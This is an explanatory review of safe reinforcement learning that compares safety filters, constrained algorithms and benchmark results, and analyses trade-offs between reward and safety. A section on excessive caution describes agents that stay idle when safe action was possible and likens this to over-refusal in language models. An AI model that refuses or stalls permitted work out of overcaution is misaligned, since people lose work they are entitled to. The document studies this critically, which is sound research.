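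The ProSh paper compares its method with five others on six simulated tasks, using three seeds. ProSh stayed within the cost limit throughout training on two running tasks, and after a short initial period on two circling tasks. On two tasks with goals and hazards, its average cost stayed below the limit, but the spread across seeds extended above it, and its return was lower than CPO's. Sauté RL stayed within the limit on those two tasks but earned almost no reward.

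### Removing the filter

To find out whether a policy is safe by itself, a tester can run it twice from the same starting points, once with the filter and once without. The run without it should take place in a simulator if accidents could hurt someone. During the run with the filter, the tester also records how often the filter intervenes and how large each correction is. Suppose four policies drive past the loading bay for 100 steps:

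| Policy's proposals | Top speed with filter | Top speed without filter | Corrections | Average size of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 1 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| Always 1.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 once, otherwise 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |

All four policies behave identically with the filter on. The number of corrections alone would be a misleading measure of how safe they are without the filter, because the second policy needs 100 corrections but is almost safe, while the third needs only one but would briefly drive at three times the limit.

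Measuring both the number and size of the filter's corrections is no substitute for running the policy without the filter. A single uncorrected action can take the robot into a state that the filter always kept it out of during training. The policy has no experience of such states, so one mistake may lead to many more. If the filter never intervenes in an episode, removing it would not have changed that episode, though it might change others.

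Markgraf and colleagues counted how often the filter corrected an action, but they left it on during testing. The filter made about 194 corrections per episode to their quadrotor policies, which would clearly have acted differently without it, but the count doesn't show how many would have crashed.

Dey and colleagues designed their method so that the policy learns from the shield, a classifier that uses past failures to learn which actions to block. They train a second policy on the blocked actions, with a penalty for each, and then train the main policy to imitate the second one in states where the shield intervened. In a continuous version of a lunar landing game, 24% of training episodes ended in failure, compared with 42% for ordinary PPO with a penalty for violations. In balancing a pole on a cart, the failure rates were 51% and 54%. Because the shield was active throughout, either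 the shield or a safer policy could have caused the improvement. Running the final policies without the shield would have shown which, but Dey and colleagues report only failures during training.

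## How much safety is gained and how much reward is lost

In most controlled comparisons, training against a cost budget greatly reduces harm. The loss of return varies far more. On some tasks the constrained policy earns almost no return, on others it earns nearly as much as the unconstrained policy, and occasionally it earns more.

### Safety Gym in 2019

Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments, which combine three robots, three tasks (driving to goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. They used three seeds per environment and a cost budget of 25. To average over such different tasks, they divided each score by that of unconstrained PPO in the same environment:

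| Measure | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final return | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.094 | 0.331 | 0.784 |
| Final excess cost | 1.0 | 0.026 | 1.132 | 0.018 | 0.593 |
| Cost rate over all of training | 1.0 | 0.245 | 1.004 | 0.265 | 0.646 |

Excess cost is the amount by which a policy's cost exceeds the budget of 25. If PPO's cost were 125, its excess would be 100, and a score of 0.026 would mean a cost of 27.6. Costs below the budget count as zero excess, so runs that fluctuate evenly around 25 still score slightly above zero. The two Lagrangian methods therefore came close to meeting the budget, but PPO-Lagrangian earned 76% less return than PPO, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 70% less than TRPO.

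CPO kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of its excess cost, so its smaller loss of reward came with a smaller gain in safety. Ray and colleagues rank any policy that exceeds its cost budget below any policy that meets it, which puts CPO behind both Lagrangian methods. They left out the safety margin that CPO's inventors had used to make up for its approximation errors, so their results may understate what CPO can do.

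The cost rate covers every step since the beginning of training, while the return comes only from the end. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.24 and cost rate of 0.245 therefore don't show that its final policy does a quarter of the work and a quarter of the harm. Suppose PPO's cost is 125 per episode throughout training, and a constrained run's cost is 125 for the first tenth and 25 after that. The constrained run's average cost is 35, or 0.28 of PPO's, although its final policy's cost is only 0.2 of PPO's. If its final return is 0.24, the final policy does 17% less harm per unit of reward than PPO, but dividing the cost rate by the return would give 17% more.

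Returns also differed widely between environments, which the averages don't show. PPO-Lagrangian kept 35% of PPO's return where hazards were sparse and 13% where they were dense. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.565 on PPO's scale with the simplest robot. With Doggo, the four-legged robot, it reached only 0.054 and PPO-Lagrangian reached 0.0, even though Doggo trained for 100 million steps, ten times as many as the other robots.

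Doggo had the same three tasks, and both unconstrained algorithms taught it to walk and earn high returns. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe walking. CPO taught Doggo to earn 55% of PPO's return, but with slightly more excess cost than PPO. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that the results may not show the best each could do.

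### Equal reductions in harm at different prices

In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) compared six methods on six tasks built with the engine of the video game Doom. The policy's only input is the player's view. Each task has three levels of difficulty, and they trained each method for 500 million steps with five seeds. All six methods build on PPO, so differences in base algorithm don't affect the comparison.

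The most successful method overall was PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier (PPOPID). Its results on the easiest level, compared with those of unconstrained PPO, show how much the price depends on the task:

| Task | What incurs a cost | Cost, PPO and PPOPID | Cost avoided | Return lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precipice Plunge | Damage from falls | 475.6, 43.9 | 91% | 5% | 18.6 |
| Armament Burden | Carrying too much | 109.3, 49.8 | 54% | 7% | 7.6 |
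| Detonator's Dilemma | Hurting bystanders or oneself | 14.3, 5.3 | 63% | 11% | 5.9 |
| Volcanic Venture | Standing on lava | 172.9, 50.5 | 71% | 12% | 5.7 |
| Remedy Rush | Picking up harmful items | 52.4, 4.9 | 91% | 25% | 3.7 |
| Collateral Damage | Killing bystanders | 41.1, 5.0 | 88% | 45% | 2.0 |

The ratio in the last column is the percentage of cost avoided for each 1% of return lost. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses it to compare safe policies with an unconstrained one. A robot that reduces cost only by doing less work, such as the delivery robot that stays in its depot on three quarters of its trips, has a ratio of 1. All six ratios in the table are higher, so PPOPID incurred less cost per unit of return than PPO on every task.

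Precipice Plunge and Collateral Damage required similar reductions in harm, but the loss of return was nine times as large in Collateral Damage. In Precipice Plunge, the player descends a cave and earns reward for depth. PPO leaps down, while PPOPID takes a winding staircase to the same bottom with little damage. In Collateral Damage, the player stands still and fires rockets at moving enemies while bystanders wander nearby. The explosions cover a wide area, so many of the shots that earn reward also put bystanders at risk, and avoiding those shots means giving up their reward.

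Remedy Rush falls between these cases. The player gathers health items from a floor that is also strewn with harmful ones, and it can steer around the harmful items or jump over them, which takes time and skill. At level 1, PPO earned 50.78 and picked up 52.44 harmful items per episode, while PPOPID earned 38.19 and picked up 4.90. Higher levels have fewer health items, more harmful ones and periods of darkness. These are the return and cost at each level:

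| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 28.21, 6.75 | 0.01, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 36.37, 5.25 | 28.75, 5.72 | 8.02, 9.74 |
| PPOPID | 38.19, 4.90 | 32.92, 5.15 | 13.51, 5.14 |
| Human player | 51.04, 5.65 | 34.72, 1.22 | 36.91, 4.22 |

At every level, the fixed penalty subtracted 1 from the reward for each harmful item. At level 1 this produced a moderately successful policy. At level 2 the policy earned almost no reward and caused almost no harm. PPOPID earned 32.92 on the same level, so a safe and useful policy was possible there.

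Tomilin and colleagues also drew heatmaps of where each policy went over its 1,000 most recent episodes. On Remedy Rush, PPOPID first wandered at random into walls, then ranged over the map, collecting reward but incurring a high safety cost. It restricted its movements when it began to reduce that cost. Later it ranged more widely again, and it ended with a high return within the cost budget. A comparison made during the restricted phase would have greatly overstated how much reward is lost to the constraint.

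Heatmaps can also show a difference that totals leave out. In Volcanic Venture, PPO circled the whole map without avoiding the lava, while PPOPID kept crossing the middle. But Tomilin and colleagues compare the heatmaps only by eye, and they don't show whether two seeds of the same method would differ as much.

### When the constraint costs nothing

On level 1 of Precipice Plunge, the policy trained with a fixed penalty did even better than PPOPID. It earned 237.7 with a cost of 0.7, while PPO earned 243.4 with a cost of 475.6, so it gave up about 2% of the return and avoided nearly all the harm. The reward counts only the depth reached, and an episode lasts a minute, so a player loses little by walking down and arriving later.

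The trade-off between safety and reward reappears at level 3, where PPO's return was 487 and PPOPID's was 54. Falls of up to 96 units cause no damage, and each further unit removes 0.1 health. At level 1, each step of the staircase is 24 units high, so walking down is harmless. At level 3, each row of pillars is on average 192 units below the last, and a fall of that height removes 9.6 health. The pillars also move up and down, so the player can avoid damage only by choosing the right pillar at the right moment.

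On level 2 of Armament Burden, the penalised policy earned more reward than unconstrained PPO (7.59 against 4.24) and had a much lower cost (6.2 against 99.6). The task is to carry weapons back to a starting zone, and carrying too many slows the player down, so a penalty for overloading also steers the policy towards faster deliveries. PPO could have learned to avoid overloading from the reward alone, but the reward comes only on delivery, long after the mistake, while the penalty is immediate.

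The ratio of cost avoided to return lost fails in this case. Cost fell by 94% and return rose by 79%, so the ratio is −1.2. That is lower than the ratio for a robot that does nothing, even though the policy improved on both measures.

Under a second set of rules for the same tasks, violations directly obstruct the agent's work. In this version of Armament Burden, an overloaded player drops everything. Even unconstrained PPO then learned to leave heavy weapons alone, and it earned 13.97. In Precipice Plunge, the first damaging fall ends the episode. PPO earned 38.4 for its opening leap, while PPO-Lagrangian learned to reach the bottom safely and earned 194.4. On the other five tasks, however, PPO-Lagrangian's return was close to zero.

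In some tasks, unconstrained training produces a safe policy. Magliano and colleagues compared their directional safety filter with unconstrained SAC, using 15 seeds for each. In an air hockey task, a simulated arm strikes a puck across a table, and in another task, a quadrotor drone follows a moving target around an obstacle. SAC's final policy was safe when it controlled the arm's velocity, but it broke the limits when it controlled the arm's acceleration. It also broke them in the drone task. The goal of the air hockey task was the same in both versions, so the way a policy controls a robot can determine whether a constraint binds.

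On the two tasks where SAC was still unsafe at the end of training, it performed somewhat better by violating the safety constraints. Magliano and colleagues nevertheless describe the filtered policies' final performance as similar, and the filter kept them safe throughout training. On a harder version of air hockey with a full robotic arm, the filtered policy learned the task and SAC did not.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the filter contains a model of how the robot moves and where its limits are, and SAC had no such model. Some of the filter's advantage may come from that model. A fairer baseline would give SAC the same information without enforcing the limits.

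### How tight the budget is

Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian at level 1 with one budget above the usual and one below. The policy stayed close to each budget and, as theory predicts, tighter budgets lowered returns. On some tasks the change in return was out of proportion to the change in budget, so the return lost at one budget is a poor guide to the loss at another.

A cost budget that is mild for one task can be severe for another. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) set the same budget of 20 on six tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. PPO-Lagrangian, trained on the true cost, had a return of 23.5 on reaching goals, but only 2.6 on pressing buttons and 1.8 on pushing a box. Its cost was close to 20 on all three. The other methods' returns also fell to near zero on buttons and pushing, which made it impossible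 to tell good methods from bad ones.

For that reason, the paper's main experiments use a separate budget for each task, scaled to its difficulty. This is sensible for ranking algorithms, but it makes the reported loss of reward depend partly on the designers' choice of budgets. A looser budget on a hard task makes that loss look smaller.

Changing a penalty weight is a less predictable way to control cost. Tomilin and colleagues tried four weights at level 1:

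| Penalty weight | Cost, Remedy Rush | Cost, Precipice Plunge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.5 | 408.4 |
| 0.5 | 23.1 | 399.1 |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.03 | 1.2 |

On Remedy Rush, the cost falls fairly steadily as the weight increases, because the policy can avoid a few more harmful items each time. On Precipice Plunge, it hardly changes until it drops sharply between weights of 0.5 and 1. This resembles the jump that theory predicts when the delivery robot chooses between a short and a long route, except that here the choice is between a leap and a staircase. The returns in this experiment differ from the main results at the same weight (18.3 against 28.2 on Remedy Rush), so the costs are more reliable than the returns.

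Even when a method sets an explicit limit on cost, other settings can change the trade-off between safety and reward. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes a version of PPO that rewards the policy for keeping the cost under the limit and gradually turns that reward into a penalty as the cost rises past it. A setting α controls how strong the safety reward can become.

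Hazra and colleagues trained two simulated running robots under a speed limit, with the budget fixed at 25. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the return but led to frequent violations. Raising it above 0.5 did not significantly improve safety. In a separate test on two goal tasks, they kept the same method and varied the budget, and the policies met a range of budgets. Anyone comparing two methods therefore has to check the cost each one reached, because equal budgets don't guarantee equal safety.

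### How much of the loss comes from training

The difference in return between two trained policies combines the price of the constraint with the failures of both training runs:

measured loss = true price + constrained run's shortfall − unconstrained run's shortfall

The reward lost to a safety constraint is the difference between the best return possible without the safety limit and the best return possible within it. This loss depends on the task and the limit, and it can't be negative. A training run's shortfall is how far its policy's return falls below the best return possible under that run's constraints, if any, and it depends on the algorithm, its settings and the length of training.

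On level 2 of Armament Burden, PPO earned a reward of 4.24 without the fixed penalty and 7.59 with it, so the measured loss from the penalty was −3.35. The best unconstrained policy earns at least as much as any constrained one, so PPO's unconstrained policy must have been at least 3.35 below the best, apart from random variation between seeds. A human player earned 16.85 on the same level, so the shortfall was probably much larger.

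On other tasks, too, human scores help to separate the reward lost to the safety constraint from the reward lost to poor training. On level 1 of Remedy Rush, the human earned a reward of 51.04 with a cost of 5.65, which matches the reward of unconstrained PPO at about a ninth of its cost. Most of PPOPID's 25% loss of reward on this task is therefore probably due to a lack of skill. However, the human's cost was slightly higher than PPOPID's, and each human score is an average of only ten episodes.

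The human could also use all the game's controls, while the policies had a reduced set. But when Tomilin and colleagues gave PPO-Lagrangian the full set, its return on this task fell from 36 to 25. The extra controls made learning harder, even if they helped the human.

In Collateral Damage at level 1, the human earned 42.3 with a cost of 4.1, about the same as PPOPID. The loss of nearly half of PPO's return may therefore come mostly from the task itself. This evidence is weaker because both the human and the policy could be far from the best safe strategy.

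On level 3 of Detonator's Dilemma, a player can push explosive barrels away from bystanders before shooting the barrels, but none of the trained policies learned to do this. Pushing a barrel earns no immediate reward, and the policies tended to avoid barrels instead.

Changing only the training schedule can recover part of the lost reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOPID on level 3 of Remedy Rush for 300 million steps and obtained a return of 6.65. When they instead spent 100 million steps on each level in turn, the return nearly tripled to 18.82. The cost rose from 3.89 to 4.90, so the second policy used only slightly more of its budget. On level 3 of Collateral Damage, the same change raised the return by a third without increasing the cost.

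Girstl and colleagues found that results also depended on the algorithm in a simpler setting, where an agent has to reach a goal in one, two or three rooms. Without costs, every algorithm they tested reached the goal. With a cost budget of 5, several did well in one room. With more rooms, most had either a high return with a high cost or a low return with a low cost. Only Girstl and colleagues' own method combined a high return with a low cost.

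OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a set of published results from a software library for safe reinforcement learning, makes it possible to compare two algorithms with their own unconstrained versions. The budget is 25 and training lasts 10 million steps. The table gives return and cost:

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid running under a speed limit | 9,116, 960 | 6,624, 6 | 8,681, 718 | 6,551, 60 |
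| Car reaching goals, level 1 | 33.4, 58 | 13.3, 22 | 36.6, 56 | 27.0, 27 |
| Car pressing buttons, level 1 | 17.5, 374 | 0.3, 56 | 22.0, 343 | −0.4, 38 |

The humanoid lost about a quarter of its return under either algorithm. It could stay within the speed limit by running more slowly and still earn reward. On the goal task, the loss differed greatly between the two algorithms at the same budget. PPO-Lagrangian lost 60% of PPO's return, while TRPO-Lagrangian lost 26% of TRPO's. TRPO-Lagrangian's average cost was slightly over budget, which explains some of its advantage, and PPO-Lagrangian's returns varied widely.

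On the button task, both constrained versions earned almost nothing and still exceeded the budget. In the same results, PPO earned 4.5 under a method that ends the episode once the cost reaches 25. A policy can therefore do some useful work before it uses up the budget, though the Lagrangian policies did almost none. In a real deployment, ending the episode would mean switching the robot off, which is safe only if a stationary robot can't cause further harm. On this task it might, because moving obstacles could still run into it.

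Better settings can also reduce the loss of reward. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that extensive tuning improved OmniSafe's algorithms in several cases, including the button tasks. Researchers who tune only their own method will therefore tend to overstate how much return the older methods necessarily lose.

The ranking of methods also changes between sets of tasks. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark with ten seeds per method and a budget of 25, names P3O as one of its two strongest methods. P3O adds a penalty to PPO's objective when the policy exceeds its budget. But in OmniSafe's results for the car reaching goals, P3O had a return of −1.1 and a cost of 51, both worse than PPO-Lagrangian's.

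PPO-Lagrangian was the only method in *CRAX* to meet every budget at the two harder levels. Sauté RL, which adds the remaining budget to what the policy observes, met the budget on two tasks but otherwise behaved much like unconstrained PPO. In OmniSafe's results for the goal-reaching task with the simplest robot, the same approach met the budget but kept only 28% of PPO's return. A large loss of reward under one algorithm is therefore weak evidence that the constraint itself requires that loss, and a small loss is convincing evidence that the constraint requires little sacrifice only if the policy also met its budget.

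## Excessive caution and inaction

A delivery robot that never leaves its depot avoids collisions but makes no deliveries. If its cost budget is zero and every road carries some risk of a collision, staying put is the best it can do. Girstl and colleagues mention the same extreme case for their agent, whose highest possible rate of reaching the goal safely is zero if the costs block its whole path. But the robot may also avoid a road it could drive without a collision because the danger was overestimated during training. That is excessive caution, which in language models takes the form of over-refusal. Or the robot may stay at the depot because it starts there and never learned to drive.

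Finding one policy that achieves a higher return within the same budget is enough to show that the constraint didn't require inaction. That policy could come from a human player, another algorithm or a hand-written rule. Failing to find one is weaker evidence, because one may still exist. Without such a policy, results like the near-zero returns on five Doom tasks under hard constraints are hard to interpret. Unused budget also suggests excessive caution, because the best policy uses all of a binding budget, but this check doesn't work when the budget is zero.

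Testers need other evidence to tell excessive caution from a lack of skill. They can start the robot halfway along the safe road and see whether it drives on to the door. They can also check whether earlier saved checkpoints delivered parcels, which would show that the robot had the skill before it stopped delivering. If the same algorithm also fails when trained on reward alone, the constraint is probably not the cause.

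The two can also be hard to separate, because too much caution early in training can stop a robot from ever acquiring the skill.

### Penalties that come before skill

Suppose the robot has only just begun to learn the long route, which pays 6. It arrives on 10% of its attempts, crashes on 30% and gets lost on the rest. With a penalty of λ = 10 per crash, an average attempt is worth

0.1 × 6 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.4

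Staying in the depot is worth 0, so training makes the robot more likely to stay. The robot then practises driving less and never becomes good enough for the route to be worth 6. At λ = 1, an average attempt would have been worth 0.3, so the robot would have kept practising.

In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) connect this problem to "primacy bias", the lasting influence of early experience on what a network learns. They trained an agent with DQN on a small island divided into squares. The agent earned a reward only at the goal, and stepping into the water brought a heavy penalty and ended the episode. They used four versions of the island so that the agent could not memorise one path.

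The agent learned low value estimates for every square, however far from the water. It could not stand still, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode ended after 100 steps. When Mani and colleagues added the distance to the nearest water to its input, the agent gave low values only to risky squares, explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal. The island and the penalty had not changed, so neither had made inaction necessary.

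Resetting the network during training is a known remedy for primacy bias in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the island environment, resets significantly increased failures and did not significantly improve performance, presumably because the network had to learn about the water again after each reset.

### The hand that does not move

Mani and colleagues also trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to turn a pen to a target orientation. Dropping the pen has a cost of 1, and the hand can't pick it up again, so a cost limit of 0.1 allows a drop in 10% of episodes.

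Training the hand with CPO under lower and lower limits on drops reduced the number of drops, but also made the policy more and more conservative. At a limit of 0.01, or one drop per 100 episodes, the hand learned nothing about the task and did not move.

Mani and colleagues call this a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change can improve even though a better policy exists. That is plausible, but the experiment alone doesn't prove it. Proving it would require showing that the hand can turn the pen while dropping it in at most 1% of episodes. Otherwise, the limit might be too strict for the task.

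*SB-TRPO* (Kanwar, Wagner and Ong, 2025) explains how CPO can get stuck in this way when the cost limit is zero. CPO's recovery steps, which ignore the reward, often produce an extremely cautious policy. Improving at the task from there usually means raising the cost for a while, since a hand that starts to move will sometimes drop the pen. CPO doesn't allow that increase.

Their own algorithm requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction it could make. If that reduction is 10 and β is 0.7, the update has to lower the predicted cost by at least 7 and can use its remaining freedom to increase the reward. Setting β to 1 recovers CPO. A smaller β lets the policy learn the task while its cost is still falling, but it doesn't help a policy that has already reached zero cost by doing nothing, because the idealised update never lets the cost rise either.

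Mani and colleagues instead give the policy more information about danger:

1. After each episode, label every state with the number of actions the agent took from there before it reached an unsafe state. If it reached none, use a fixed maximum, which was 40 for the hand.
2. Train a second network on recent episodes to predict the probability of each range of labels from the current state.
3. Add these probabilities, called a safety representation, to what the policy observes.

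The policy can then tell risky states from safe ones early in training, as the island agent could when it knew its distance from the water. Here are the average results for CPO over five seeds:

| Task | Performance, without and with the representation | Harm during training, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen | Return of 4,154 and 7,176 | 6,667 and 4,797 failures |
| Driving in traffic | Success rate of 9% and 47% | Total cost of 2,715 and 1,997 |
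| Reaching goals | Return of 6.25 and 11.63 | Cost per step of 0.0161 and 0.0149 |
| Pressing buttons | Return of 0.91 and 2.21 | Cost per step of 0.0164 and 0.0153 |

Performance and safety improved together on all four tasks, which suggests that plain CPO had been giving up reward unnecessarily. However, the harm in the table covers all of training, so it doesn't show whether each final policy met its limit. The pen results also come from a limit of 0.1, which Mani and colleagues chose because policies trained at 0 learned nothing. Those results don't show that the representation would have moved the hand at a limit of 0.01.

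Changing the algorithm had an effect of similar size. CRPO, which alternates between increasing reward and reducing cost, had a return of 7,893 on the pen task without the representation. That was higher than CPO's return with the representation, although CRPO had more failures (5,752).

The kind of information also mattered. When Mani and colleagues gave the policy an estimate of its current probability of failure, CPO did not improve, because its own cost estimates already contained that information. They also acknowledge a weakness in counting steps. An agent at the start of a long one-way track that ends in danger cannot escape, but the representation rates its position as safe because the danger is many steps away.

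### Overestimated costs

Many algorithms use a safety critic, a network that estimates the cost or chance of failure that will follow an action. If its estimates are too high, the policy avoids safe actions. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) reports that at the start of training the critic predicts that most actions will fail and wrongly rejects most of the safe ones that would increase the reward.

Some designers overestimate on purpose. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains the critic to exaggerate the probability of failure, so that errors are more likely to be on the safe side. This can affect the policy in two ways. Suppose a robot with a cost budget of 5 can pass a hazard at three distances:

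| Distance | True cost | Estimate raised evenly | Estimate raised and flattened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 m | 4 | 24 | 29 |
| 2 m | 0 | 20 | 29 |

The robot can still learn from the evenly raised estimate that moving away from the hazard lowers the cost. But no distance appears to meet the budget, so if training sets λ from these estimates, λ keeps rising until the reward has little effect on the policy. The flattened estimate gives the robot little information about which way to move.

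*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that conservative critics often inflate or flatten cost estimates, which stalls the policy's improvement. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic raises its cost estimates mainly where it is uncertain, and doubles the weight on this increase where the predicted cost is above average. For the states and actions with the most uncertain estimates, it also derives new estimates from similar states and actions with low uncertainty.

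They compared it with an ordinary critic, a conservative critic and DDPG, an algorithm without a constraint. These are the rewards and costs on five of their six tasks:

| Task | DDPG | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching goals, level 2 | 8.74, 5.36 | 7.54, 5.65 | 8.65, 5.28 | 8.84, 5.05 |
| Car pressing buttons, level 1 | 6.20, 9.50 | 5.12, 5.96 | 5.48, 5.57 | 6.38, 6.01 |
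| Car pressing buttons, level 2 | 7.51, 10.30 | 2.48, 4.04 | 6.45, 6.49 | 7.69, 6.32 |
| Robot arm reaching a target | −4.36, 8.19 | 1.98, 3.18 | −1.53, 3.91 | 3.92, 3.20 |
| Running under a speed limit | 5.71, 21.82 | 3.19, 0.32 | 4.13, 2.71 | 3.76, 0.20 |

On the harder button task, the uncertain critic earned three times the reward of the ordinary critic, but its safety cost was more than 50% higher. Compared with the conservative critic, it had a higher reward and a slightly lower cost. On the easier button task, its cost was higher than the conservative critic's. The headline figure of about 40% fewer violations matches the comparison with unconstrained DDPG on the easier task.

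A conservative critic, which overestimates costs, does not always produce a more cautious policy. On four of the six tasks, the policy trained with the conservative critic got more reward than the one trained with the ordinary critic, and on three it also had a clearly higher cost.

Bethell and colleagues also compared each critic's map of costs on the level 2 goal task with the true one. The error in the slopes, which guide the policy, was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 0.10 for their uncertain critic. Yet the conservative critic's larger error did little visible damage to the return. Its policy had a return of 8.65 on that task, almost as high as the 8.84 with the uncertain critic and higher than the 7.54 with the ordinary one.

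Critics can also underestimate costs, which makes a policy take too many risks. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) checks for this by comparing the critic's estimates with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The same check would reveal overestimates. But if a policy never leaves the depot, its own episodes contain no driving, so the tester has to force some trips along the safe road.

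More training doesn't necessarily correct the estimates. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, point out that a safer policy produces fewer violations for the critic to learn from. They prove, under several assumptions, that the upper bound on the critic's relative error grows as the policy becomes safer. The actual error may grow less than the bound, and the estimates may be too high or too low. To counter this, they train a second policy that seeks violations and let it collect half of the data whenever more than 95% of the states visited appear safe. This is practical in a simulator, but deliberately seeking violations would be hard to justify on a real road.

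### Stricter measures of risk

A policy may also be cautious because the designer cares about the worst episodes more than the average. The designer can then limit CVaR, the average cost over the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR = (1/α) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes stay at or below. Suppose route A costs 100 in 1% of episodes and nothing otherwise, while route B always costs 2. In 1,000 episodes on route A, ten cost 100. The worst 5% are those ten and forty others that cost nothing, so their average cost is (10 × 100)/50 = 20.

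| Route | Average cost | Average over the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20 |
| B | 2 | 2 |

A budget of 5 on the average cost allows both routes, but the same budget on CVaR allows only B. This result depends on the choice of α, because if CVaR covers the worst 20% of episodes, route A averages exactly 5 and the budget allows it.

The CVaR limit rules out route A, even though 1,000 trips cost about 1,000 in total on route A and 2,000 on route B. That is reasonable if one accident of size 100 is worse than fifty of size 2, for example because the large one kills somebody. If the costs are repair bills, a company with many robots would do better on route A.

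Under this limit, an agent that takes route B is only as cautious as the constraint requires. Training can also produce a more cautious policy that avoids B as well. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) shows this kind of excess caution in an experiment where an agent has to cross a maze by one of two paths. The short path passes a place where a guard is present in some episodes, and the agent can't observe in advance whether the guard is there. Passing has a cost of 2 without the guard and 20 with it. The long path always has a cost of 4.

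The budget is 5 and α is 0.05. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path's average cost is 0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 20 = 4.7, which is within budget, but its CVaR is 20, so a risk-averse agent should take the long path. The agent loses 1 point for each of the first 32 steps and earns 16 at the goal. Ignoring a bonus of 1 in one corner, meant to encourage exploration, an agent that never reaches the goal scores −32, while even a slow trip along the long path scores −16.

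Agents trained with Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), a version of SAC that limits CVaR, often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues attribute this to an overestimate of the long path's cost, which kept the agents from exploring it. Their remedy, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), trains several cost critics and uses the disagreement between their estimates to measure uncertainty. When choosing exploratory actions, it raises its reward estimate and lowers its cost estimate in proportion to that uncertainty.

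Suppose two critics estimate the long path's cost at 4 and 8, so the average, 6, is over budget. For exploration, ORAC subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation, which is 2 here. McCarthy and colleagues used a multiple of 2 in the maze, which lowers the estimate to 6 − 2 × 2 = 2 and makes the path look worth trying. After enough trips, both critics' estimates should settle near the true cost of 4. The policy that ORAC trains for deployment still has to meet the usual CVaR limit.

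| Chance of a guard | SAC with a limit on average cost | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 of 10 runs | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The table shows how many runs learned the long path. All the SAC runs took the short path, which their limit allowed. Over both settings, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and WCSAC in 9. Both had the same maze and the same limit, so the constraint did not cause WCSAC's failures.

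The gains were smaller elsewhere. On a Safety Gymnasium goal task with α = 0.5, ORAC's return was 34.2 and WCSAC's was 33.8, a gap smaller than the spread between seeds. On a button task at the same α, ORAC's return was slightly lower, but it stayed within the CVaR limit, which WCSAC narrowly exceeded.

In a simulation of a building's energy use with random power cuts, SAC with a limit on average cost scored −606, ORAC −1,299 and WCSAC −1,418. ORAC closed about 15% of the gap between WCSAC and SAC. Some of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because SAC exceeded its limit, even though that limit was looser. ORAC also does not guarantee safe exploration, as McCarthy and colleagues concede, because an agent that deliberately assumes low costs will sometimes be wrong.

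### When inaction is the right answer

Kanwar and colleagues argue that a budget such as 25 suits wear and tear or battery use, but robots near people must avoid collisions entirely. If a machine can't do its task without risking an irreversible accident, its designer may want it to leave the task undone.

This is a good defence of caution when the constraint requires it, but it does not justify the caution of the island agent or the maze agent, which could both have reached the goal within their limits. The defence also depends on inaction being harmless. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) recommends inaction as a default for an uncertain system only "in cases where this is safe", and lists asking a human for help as another option. Stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe. Doing nothing before a power cut is not safe for the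 controller in the building simulation either, because it needs a charged battery to keep the rooms at a comfortable temperature.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, replace inaction with a fallback policy that is already known to be safe, though not very good at the task. At each step, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost that would follow if the agent took its next action and then handed over to the fallback. With a budget of 10, a cost so far of 4 and an estimate of 5, the agent goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the fallback takes over at once. (This leaves out discounting.)

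The new policy trains in a learned model of the environment, where it can try dangerous actions without hurting anyone. A training episode ends whenever the fallback would have taken over, and the policy then receives a conservative estimate of the reward the fallback would have collected from that point. Avoiding the handover therefore increases the policy's reward only when the policy can safely do better than the fallback.

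Wendl and colleagues prove that the agent stays within budget throughout learning with high probability if the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and the fallback is safe. They tested the method, which requires a safe fallback from the start, in simulation and on a real robot.

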